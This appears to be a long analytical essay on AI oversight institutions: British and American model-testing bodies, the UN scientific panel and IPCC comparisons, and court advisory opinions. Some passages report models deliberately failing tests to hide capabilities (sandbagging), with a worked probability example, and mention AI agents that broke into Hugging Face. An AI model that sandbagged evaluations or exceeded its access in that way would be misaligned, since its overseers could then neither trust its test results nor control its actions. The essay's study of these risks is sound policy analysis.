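In its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The committee identified ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Five concern information that the government does not reliably get: no statutory access to models, no independent check of developers' safety claims, no compulsory assessment before high-risk deployment, no compulsory incident reporting, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

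Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether its models meet it. Former employees described commercial pressures and contracts that discouraged staff from speaking up.

Under the proposal, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept and AISI would give them technical evidence. A new regulator would enforce the rules. It could require independent verification of a company's claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. A material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. These powers would apply while a company was still developing a model, closing a gap that the EU's AI Act arguably leaves for models in testing.

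Keeping AISI out of enforcement encourages developers to cooperate with it. They now give it models with the safeguards removed, partly because its testers cannot punish them for what they find. If the testers could prohibit a release, companies would have reason to send lawyers to meetings and share only what the law required. Companies would still be somewhat more cautious if the regulator could prohibit a release based on AISI's evidence, but compulsory access would make up for some of the lost cooperation.

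Staffing could be the harder problem. A regulator that had to decide whether to halt a training run would need some of the same skills as AISI. It could borrow AISI's testers or rely on their reports, but it might then find it hard to challenge them. It could also hire its own testers, but it would be competing for them with AISI and the companies.

The proposal would also leave AISI inside the science department. The committee says that Parliament, the public and the companies are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. The bill would have to turn that principle into a duty to publish to protect the testers from a minister who wanted to suppress a finding.

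Governments normally answer a select committee within about two months, so a reply would be due by January 2027. Burnham's statements at the end of November give some indication of what it might contain. One of his four principles for the G20 is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, which is close to the committee's position. But in its release, 10 Downing Street asks AI companies to be transparent and offers AISI's help with independent evaluation, without ordering them to do anything. The cyber security and resilience bill it mentions covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, and creates no right to test a model.

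Burnham also pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Extra testers would help AISI only with models that companies give it access to. In October Narayan had promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the plans he announced alongside it contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro.

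### The American centre and the classified assessment

The American centre also changed direction in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and shifted its emphasis to American competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Its daily work changed less. It still tested models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

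Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. Both companies renegotiated them in 2026, and after the May signings all five major American developers were taking part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

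In the same month the White House prepared an executive order that would have added a second, more secretive form of testing. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The version he signed on 2 June allows 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies in charge must consult.

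Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.

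A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the standard. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the two can choose together. The 30 days are therefore counted back from a limited early release, not necessarily from the public one. A company that first gave its model to a few banks and utilities for a month would give officials another month to prepare for the general release.

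All participation is voluntary. Under the order, section 3 cannot be read to authorise a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The order places no restrictions on "covered" models, so the label alone does not prevent a release.

The American centre has no clear place in this scheme. It is supposed to be industry's main point of contact, but the order gave the main technical decision to the NSA and did not mention the centre. The order mentioned the director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, only as the person through whom the agencies consult the Commerce Secretary. However, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that the centre plays some part in the resulting framework.

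Secrecy is another difficulty. The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the definition will probably emerge from within the classified process. Developers will see the results only "as appropriate". No provision requires the agencies to publish anything or report to Congress. The White House declared the voluntary framework final on 3 August, two days after the deadline, without disclosing the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

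Governments have good reasons to classify the material in such a test. A benchmark that includes real weaknesses in military networks would help an attacker, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to look less capable. These reasons do not obviously apply to the threshold, the number of models tested, or how many of those were found to be covered.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days were too short. The scheme also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The centre's own tests would remain the main federal check on such a model. Staff at IAPS, a think tank, view the order more favourably, as a start on building the institutions that more capable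 models will require.

### Reforms for the American system

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy organisation, has proposed a statutory testing institute whose director would advise the president. In the Mythos episode, a director with a right to brief the president could at least have shown him the centre's results, though the president could still have preferred the opinion of business leaders.

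The risk is that a president will choose a director whose advice he expects to like. He could also remove a director he disliked, since a statute without provisions on dismissal would not have protected Collin Burns from removal. The House Science Committee's draft bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself bring the director closer to the president or reduce political control over the director.

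The administration has meanwhile tried to bring the centre closer to the White House without a statute. Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly with him in about April 2026, according to CNA. In October the White House was planning to have three senior officials from the centre report to those two, after what one official described as coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Trump had also just created a White House task force to recommend a federal response to AI risks. The new reporting lines could well get test results to decision-makers faster, but they would also put the testers under the people who have to defend the decisions afterwards.

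Another proposal is to have independent experts assess models alongside the classified process. The NSA would keep its secret benchmarks, while evaluators outside the intelligence agencies tested the same models with methods that others could inspect. Congress and hospital managers could then read at least one assessment, and officials would get a warning if the two teams disagreed. A disagreement might only mean that the teams had used different tests, so both would need to include some of the same tasks. The main obstacle is that companies would have to trust a second group with access to an unreleased model, and each additional copy would increase the risk of theft.

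The boldest option short of licensing is to make evaluation compulsory but give the testers no power to block release. The developer would hand over the model, wait for a fixed period, and then be free to launch. This legal requirement would need an act of Congress, and critics would say that a compulsory wait is a form of preclearance. That objection would have merit if the wait were 90 days, but it is weaker if the wait is limited to two or three weeks and the company can continue its own preparations during that time.

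An official who could not stop a model's release could still use such an evaluation to warn hospitals, speed up software repairs or ask the company to limit access. These measures would reduce the harm from a dangerous model but wouldn't prevent it. The American government also has other powers. It used export controls against Mythos and Fable, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Compulsory evaluation would give officials better evidence for deciding whether to use those powers.

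### Testers as government employees

Keeping testers inside government makes the most sense for questions like the minister's. Staff with security clearance can combine a test result with secret intelligence about which criminal groups or foreign states are looking for such a tool. They can also work on classified networks, which the American agreements allow. Companies may be more willing to share an unreleased model with a government that can protect it than with a university laboratory, although this depends on the government.

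Speed is another advantage. Burnham received AISI's letter on a Sunday and quoted it to MPs the next day. The EU's panel, with its votes and two-week deadlines, could hardly have responded as quickly.

The same closeness lets ministers redirect or silence their advisers. In 2025 both governments changed their institutes' names and priorities within four months of each other. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped its centre from publishing model assessments. In November Burnham asked for AISI's letter to be published, but the choice was his. He would probably have been less willing to publish a letter in which the directors called his own plans for AI dangerous. The British government also wants to attract AI companies and investment, so it would not welcome an alarming finding about a company it is courting.

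Ministers can also influence testers without giving an order. An institute that depends on ministers for its budget and on developers for access to models has reason to avoid questions that would annoy either. If it decides not to run a test, there are no results that could later leak, as a suppressed report might.

Moving the testers out of government would remove the political pressure, but they would lose their security clearance and perhaps their access to models. A more modest remedy would keep them in government and take the decision about publication away from ministers. Within a fixed period, the institute would publish a short finding on every model it tested, including the number of attempts and the main uncertainties, and would withhold only what could help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. It would also list the models it had requested but not received. Ministers could still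 reject the advice, but Parliament and the public would know what it was.

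## International scientific assessments

AISI sent its letter to one prime minister and the American centre gives its results to one administration, but most governments have no testers of their own. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to understand how quickly AI is changing. It also found that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

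An international assessment gives governments a shared account of the published research. Experts from many countries read the studies, judge how reliable they are and write up what they agree on. They don't test models themselves. Two such assessments of AI exist, the International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN panel.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report dates from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where the British government announced that Yoshua Bengio would chair a review of the science of advanced AI. Independent writers draft the chapters. About thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. Bengio and the writers decide how to respond, and panel members cannot veto any of the text.

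The International AI Safety Report first came out as an interim edition in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Yearly editions soon proved too slow. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done far better than earlier ones on several hard reasoning tests, so the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note about it at the front. The team also issued two shorter "key updates" in 2025, one in October on new capabilities and one in November on technical safeguards.

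When asked at a session in New Delhi what had changed between the two editions, Bengio pointed to AI agents that run for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Five months later, agents of this kind broke into Hugging Face. A reader of the report would have known to expect this sort of accident, but not when or at which company it would happen.

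Governments do not approve the text of the International AI Safety Report, so they can withdraw their support with few consequences. The United States backed the first full edition but declined to back the second, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed when the second came out.

### How the UN panel came about

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one report a year that synthesises existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may add thematic briefs whenever they think it necessary, which amounts to an own-initiative power. Their mandate excludes military AI.

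An open call for candidates in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Each nomination had to include a disclosure of conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people based on expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, with "due consideration" for candidates governments had nominated. No more than two could share a nationality or affiliation, and none could be a UN employee.

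The Assembly appointed all 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had asked for the recorded vote, which covered only the appointments; the resolution itself had passed without a vote. The American delegate called the panel and its associated conference a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Two Americans joined the panel despite their government's vote. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, whose links to a state-owned bank it regarded as a possible conflict of interest.

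The members had less than five months to write their first report. They split into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. All 40 met online every week and once in person, in Madrid in April. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions. Bengio described these arrangements to the General Assembly on 19 June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

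His co-chair, Maria Ressa, told the same meeting that members from different countries had reached consensus surprisingly easily, but that needing agreement among 40 people makes a text more moderate. She said governments would therefore be reading "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

The July 2026 report was preliminary, although Minkara (2026) had announced in an article for the UN's Washington information centre that the first annual report would appear that month.

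The panel's reports feed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The first full session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue cannot regulate, and its formal product is a summary by two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the 2027 session in New York will also look for "common understandings" among governments, which will go into a UN review of digital policy. At that review the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference, so the governments the panel advises could change or end its mandate within two years of its first meeting.

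### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the oldest large body of this kind. Its scientists write long chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then meet for about a week to go through the summary sentence by sentence. Any delegation can object to a phrase, and a sentence passes once nobody objects. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters.

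Governments that have approved a summary find it hard to disown. A minister who calls a finding alarmist has to explain why her own delegation agreed to it. Approval also forces officials in every capital to read the summary closely, and no one can guarantee that they read the AI reports as closely.

The commitment has limits, as the response to the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming showed. Governments approved its summary in October, though the United States stated at the approval meeting that it did not endorse the specific findings. In December the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the report, and the conference instead welcomed its "timely completion". Still, the four governments disputed only the wording of the conference's response and did not reopen the findings.

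Government approval makes assessments slower and more cautious. In 2014, governments meeting in Berlin removed figures from an IPCC summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some delegations feared the grouping would weaken their position in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the chapters, which far fewer people read. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

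A six-year assessment cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become at least a thousand times longer in six years. It would be quicker for governments to approve only a short summary each year, but any government could block the summary, including one that voted against the panel's members. If the United States agreed to a sentence on loss of control, that sentence would carry great weight, but reaching agreement would probably take many months and might weaken the sentence considerably.

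| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Chair recruits writers; governments nominate reviewers | Secretary-General recommends; General Assembly appoints | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects |
| Governments' role in the text | Comments from their nominees, without a veto | None | Line-by-line approval of the summary |
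| Full reports | Roughly yearly | Yearly by mandate; first full one due in 2027 | Every six to seven years |
| Faster products | Key updates | Thematic briefs | Special reports |

### Competing designs

In August 2024, before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a proposal for two parallel tracks. One, under the UN, would involve governments closely and cover AI broadly. The other would be independent and led by scientists, and would build on the report that Bengio chairs by assessing the risks from advanced AI more frequently. The reasoning was that no single body could both win the trust of nearly 200 governments and keep up with the technology.

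Governments have ended up with something close to Carnegie's plan, though the UN panel is more independent of them than the plan's UN track would have been. The two tracks are also less separate than the plan suggests, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. He also sits on the EU's scientific panel. He is an obvious choice for each post, but a minister should not count agreement among the three bodies as three separate confirmations.

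While governments were negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, proposed a different balance in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). A committee of experts would draft the annual report, and a council of states above it could review the text and add footnotes. Working groups would publish reports twice a year, and special ones when needed, as preliminary drafts without having to wait for the committee.

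A footnote would let a government record its dissent without changing the finding, and readers could see who disagreed and why. They could also see that the other governments had read the finding and not objected, which is part of what IPCC approval achieves. Dozens of these footnotes might make the science look more contested than it is, but that seems a smaller danger than letting governments veto findings.

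The negotiators adopted neither the council nor the footnotes. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the talks, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations article. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel that governments could use to influence it. The two sides could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution. A plenary of all member states decides such rules in the IPCC, but the UN panel's members have had to work out their own. In February, Britain urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they decided.

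Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, argues in a 2025 position paper that NeurIPS, one of the field's largest research conferences, should produce a scientific consensus on AI policy. He says existing bodies gather and summarise evidence, but none produces such a consensus. NeurIPS already brings together thousands of specialists and would not need a UN vote. He responds to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists also had to build their consensus.

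Industry could still influence the result under his proposal, because AI companies sponsor NeurIPS and employ many of the people who publish there. Ministers could ignore the result even more easily than they can ignore the UN panel, because no government would have nominated the experts or promised to receive their findings. A survey of NeurIPS authors could still help the panel by showing how widely researchers beyond its 40 members share its conclusions.

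### Is the UN panel independent?

A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it gave readers too little information to judge the panel's independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its*). They say they have no evidence of capture and do not doubt the members' integrity. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The UN's own documents support some complaints from these researchers and other critics more strongly than others.

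Oweke writes that four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The list of members also includes Maximilian Nickel and Silvio Savarese, who have held research posts at Meta and Salesforce, so the count of four is plausible. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page openly includes the private sector among the members' backgrounds. Resolution 79/325 bars UN staff from the panel but not employees of AI companies. The EU excludes such employees from its own panel. Four people cannot control a group of 40, but a single specialist can strongly influence a chapter on her own subject.

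When asked about its panel's independence, the UN points out that members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The resolution requires this both at nomination and afterwards, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures and names no committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues note that the IPCC also keeps its experts' declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them, while the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database.

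**Donors.** The resolution gave the panel no new money. It told the Secretary-General to provide support "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which must be public, though it does not specify whether their size must be. Tucker and colleagues say the preliminary report's donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and object that the report gave no amounts or conditions. The need for money can also put the panel's leaders in an awkward position, as when Bengio asked governments at the June briefing to pay for more in-person meetings.

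In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, published in September, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN does not mention the alleged ties or any actual conflict in its FAQ. An itemised list of donations and interests would let outsiders determine whether the allegation is true.

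**Control by governments.** Tucker and colleagues also found it unclear whether states could filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. The documents indicate fairly clearly that they cannot. The resolution contains no approval step, the UN states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the panel claims full discretion over the content in its preliminary report. The secretariat's influence is a more reasonable worry. Oweke recalls that member states did not want to place the secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate. That office now coordinates it, with staff from two other UN agencies. The UN says that the secretariat's role is "enabling" and that it does not direct the science. But its tasks include "substantive support" when the panel asks for it, and a busy panel member, working as a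 volunteer, could easily ask it for a first draft.

The panel's stated job is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but the Umeå researchers argue that its preliminary report smooths over disagreement. The report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The researchers misquote this as the stronger claim that "no member endorses every point", but their criticism still holds. Ressa's remark about the floor and the ceiling supports it. If some members were more worried than the agreed text suggests, governments cannot tell how many there were or what worried them. The critics want competing views set out side by side, in wording that shows how strong the evidence is for each.

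**Developers' evidence.** The panel warns that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities also rest heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. One of its main charts uses scores on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with OpenAI funding. The panel has little choice, because it may only synthesise existing research and has no right to test models. It could still mark which findings depend on a company's own figures, which would take almost no effort.

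Critics also disagree with each other about the panel's priorities. Tucker and colleagues think the report gives too much space to catastrophic risk and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects that the report encourages the rapid spread of AI in poorer countries, which could make those countries more dependent on the companies whose power it warns about. He argues that a "non-political" panel cannot avoid politics when it decides what counts as an opportunity or a risk. The same is true of any assessment, which is a good reason for the panel to explain how it chose its topics.

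### What the minister can learn from it

The minister cannot get an answer about one unreleased model from any international assessment. The experts have not seen the model, and the resolution includes no way for her to ask them questions.

International scientific assessments can change how an official interprets her own testers' results. The UN panel reports that some models may recognise when they are being tested, and could then hide what they can do. Let *p* be her estimate, before the test, of the probability that a model is capable of a task, and *f* the chance that a capable model would fail every attempt. If an incapable model always fails, then after a complete failure her estimate should be *pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*).

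Suppose she starts with a 25% estimate that the model is capable, and it fails all 20 attempts. If a capable model would fail them all only 5% of the time (*f* = 5%), her estimate falls to 1.6%. But if there is also a 40% chance that a capable model would notice the test and deliberately fail, *f* rises to 43% and her estimate falls only to about 12.5%. A minister with a threshold of 10% would let the model through in the first case but not in the second.

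The 40% figure is invented, and the panel gives no such number for any model. But the panel does give her a reason to ask her testers whether they looked for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. It describes one method, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity for evidence of dishonesty, and notes that outsiders can use it on a closed model only with deeper access than they usually get. If her testers lacked that access, she should trust a reassuring result less.

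Thematic briefs are the panel's quickest product. The first, published on 21 September 2026, covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It came out roughly two months after the events, which is fast for a group of 40 volunteers. Oweke cautions that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". The panel's members relied on disclosures by the two companies and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

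In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping the agents did not show that people could control more capable ones. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It makes no recommendations, but describes practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt. It also finds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, which is particularly relevant to an international body. A minister could use this finding to argue for sharing incident reports with other governments, whatever she decides about the model.

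### Which decisions cite these reports?

Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the UN brief on the day it came out and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it. On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The two documents share a subject, but there is no sign that either relied on the other, and the governments had probably settled most of their wording before the brief was public. The declaration is a statement of intent and does not oblige the 22 countries to act.

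The International AI Safety Report has had more time to reach lawmakers, and its clearest influence is indirect. After California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. They drew on the international report in their own report, published in June 2025. The state legislature cited the academics' work in the findings of SB 53, which the governor signed that September. The law requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The academics also used other sources, and the legislature had its own reasons for passing the law, so the international report was only a small influence on it.

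No government appears to have cited either assessment as the basis for a decision about a particular model. The United States placed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026, before the UN panel had published anything. According to Tucker and colleagues, the resulting suspension lasted 18 days, and officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion. Even the panel's quickest brief would have arrived more than a month after the suspension ended.

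## Advisory opinions from courts, and court-like hearings on technical facts

No tester or scientific panel can answer the legal question of whether American law allowed officials to suspend Mythos and Fable in 2026. In some legal systems, a government can ask a court such a question before it acts. The court answers with an advisory opinion, which does not bind any party.

Courts also test disputed evidence by letting each side question the other's witnesses. In 1975 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed using this method outside the law, expanding a plan for judging scientific disputes that he had first published in 1967. Scientists would argue opposite sides of a technical dispute before a panel of other scientists, who would rule on the facts and leave the policy to politicians. Journalists later called this a "science court".

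### Asking the International Court of Justice

Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the International Court of Justice in The Hague, the UN's main court, for an opinion on any legal question. Other UN bodies and agencies need the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about questions that arise in their own work. In 1996 the court refused to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, because the law of war fell outside the agency's work on health. On the same day it answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

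No single state can request an opinion, nor can a company or a scientific panel, and the court cannot issue one on its own initiative. The minister would therefore have to persuade many other states to ask on her behalf, as the Pacific island state of Vanuatu did with climate change. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), 132 states co-sponsored that request, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 29 March 2023.

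Under Article 65 of its Statute, the court "may" answer a question, so it can decline, but under its own case law it does so only for "compelling reasons". A vaguely worded question is not a compelling reason, because the judges can interpret it themselves. In the climate case, one participant worried that an answer would amount to making new law. The court replied that it only states existing law, even if it has to specify how far that law reaches.

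The harder condition for the minister to meet is that the question must be about law. This would rule out "Can this model break into a hospital network?" but would probably allow "What must a state do to stop a company on its territory from releasing a model that could harm other countries?"

### How the court heard the climate case

The court invited UN member states to send written statements, and then comments on each other's statements. International organisations could take part if the judges thought they had useful information, and those admitted included OPEC, the oil exporters' group. The court received 91 written statements and held ten days of hearings in December 2024. Four judges then put questions to the participants, 67 of whom replied in writing.

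Campaign groups could also send papers, but these did not become part of the case file. Companies could not make submissions themselves. In a case about AI, a developer would have to rely on its government to present its evidence, even though the developer would know far more about the model than anyone in the courtroom.

The President of the court extended the deadlines three times, mostly at the request of small island states and their organisations, and the opinion came out on 23 July 2025, nearly 28 months after the court was asked for it. At the rates of progress that the UN's AI panel cites, the software tasks that AI systems can complete would become at least 15 times longer in that time. An opinion that depended on what current models can do would therefore be out of date when it was published, though an opinion on general duties could still apply.

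### What the judges did with the science

On 26 November 2024, six days before the hearings, the judges met privately with past and present IPCC authors. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, attended with eight other scientists. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* describes the arrangement as unusual. It was a sensible way to educate judges, but the participating states could not question what the scientists told them.

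In its opinion, the court relied mainly on the IPCC's reports for the science. It reproduced the panel's findings with their confidence labels, such as "high confidence" that climate change has caused substantial damage to ecosystems. It did not weigh rival experts, because the participants agreed that these reports were the best available science. Governments had already gone through the IPCC's summaries line by line, so contesting them in The Hague would have been awkward. According to IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), the judges adopted the opinion unanimously.

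A court asked about AI would have no such agreed record, because governments do not approve the reports of the UN's AI panel. The judges could still use those reports, but a state could dispute a finding without contradicting anything its own officials had approved.

The court can handle scientific disputes. In a binding case that Australia brought against Japan over whaling in the Antarctic, which ended in 2014, lawyers cross-examined the experts on both sides. An expert called by Japan conceded that the scientists in Japan's whaling programme had not always explained clearly how they decided the number of whales to kill. The judges gave a good deal of weight to those unexplained sample sizes when they ruled that the programme was not for scientific research. In the climate proceedings, written questions took the place of cross-examination.

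An AI minister could use some of the legal reasoning in the climate opinion. Under the opinion, states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and whether a risk triggers the duty depends on the probability and severity of the harm. These are close to the *p* and *L* of the minister's calculation. The duty requires states to be diligent rather than to succeed, and it requires more of states with greater capabilities. Parts of it bind every state, including those outside the climate treaties. But the opinion is about the environment, so lawyers would have to argue by analogy that a similar duty covers a cyber attack by an AI agent.

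The court could also leave the hardest part of a question open. In its 1996 opinion for the General Assembly, it could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its own survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that part of the opinion, and the president's casting vote adopted it.

### What governments did with three opinions

An advisory opinion is not binding in itself. States can agree in a treaty to accept one as decisive, and some have done so for disputes about the UN's legal immunities. Otherwise, its effect depends on what governments and other courts choose to do with it.

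In its 2004 advisory opinion on the Wall, the court found, by 14 votes to 1, that the sections of the barrier Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory were unlawful and that Israel had to dismantle them. The General Assembly voted 150 to 6 to demand that Israel comply. Israel rejected the opinion and kept building, and the barrier still stands.

Israel did move parts of the route, but little of this was due to the opinion. Israel's Supreme Court had ordered changes nine days before the opinion came out. In a 2005 case about the settlement of Alfei Menashe, the Israeli judges considered the opinion but declined to follow its conclusion, mainly because they thought the judges in The Hague had lacked the facts about security. Israel had argued in The Hague only that the court should not answer the question, and had not presented its military evidence. The Israeli judges still ordered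 the government to reconsider the route around Alfei Menashe, based on their own reasoning.

In its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Islands, the court found by 13 votes to 1 that Britain had unlawfully separated the islands from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent, and that it must end its administration of them as rapidly as possible. The General Assembly gave Britain six months to do so. Britain let the deadline pass and pointed out that the opinion was only advisory.

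The opinion had more effect later. In 2021 an international tribunal on the law of the sea, hearing a boundary dispute between Mauritius and the Maldives, relied on the opinion to treat Mauritius's sovereignty over the islands as settled. Britain opened negotiations in 2022, and in May 2025 it signed a treaty that would transfer the islands and lease back the military base on Diego Garcia for 99 years. British ministers defended the treaty partly by arguing that further legal rulings could endanger the base. Ratification became less certain in January 2026, when President Trump attacked the deal, which his administration had welcomed.

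Here the opinion probably mattered a good deal, but diplomatic pressure and the value of a secure base also pushed Britain towards a settlement. The signature came more than six years after the opinion, and a third government could still put the outcome in doubt.

**Climate, 2025.** This opinion is too recent to judge fairly, and no single state has to carry it out, but the conduct of the United States shows the opinion's limits. The United States had begun to leave the Paris Agreement before the court ruled. It completed its withdrawal in January 2026 and announced in the same month that it would also leave the underlying UN climate convention and the IPCC. By the court's reasoning, a state outside the treaties still has a general duty to prevent harm and has to show that its policies meet that duty, but the court cannot make the United States do so.

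Of the three opinions, Chagos had the clearest influence on a government, through a second tribunal and the prospect of more cases. An opinion on AI would need similar support, for example from national judges who relied on it in lawsuits against regulators or developers.

### National courts: Canada answers, the United States refuses

Canada's Supreme Court Act lets the federal cabinet refer important questions "of law or fact" to the Supreme Court, which has a duty to answer them with reasons. Provincial cabinets can refer questions to their own courts of appeal. The Supreme Court may still decline a question that is too political or too vague, as it explained in its 1998 opinion on whether Quebec could secede.

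Canadian governments usually treat advisory opinions as if they were binding. In October 2023, in a reference that began with Alberta's cabinet, the Supreme Court concluded that much of the federal law on assessing the impact of large projects went beyond Parliament's powers. The opinion did not strike the law down, but Parliament amended it the following June. Parliament had a clear incentive to do so, because the same judges would hear the next lawsuit against the law. Israel faced no such risk, because the International Court of Justice can only decide a dispute between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

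The Supreme Court of Canada would be poorly placed to answer a minister's technical questions about an AI model, even though the government can refer questions of fact to it. Its nine judges are lawyers who cannot test a model, and references are mostly about constitutional law. References also take time, and the opinion on same-sex marriage took about 17 months.

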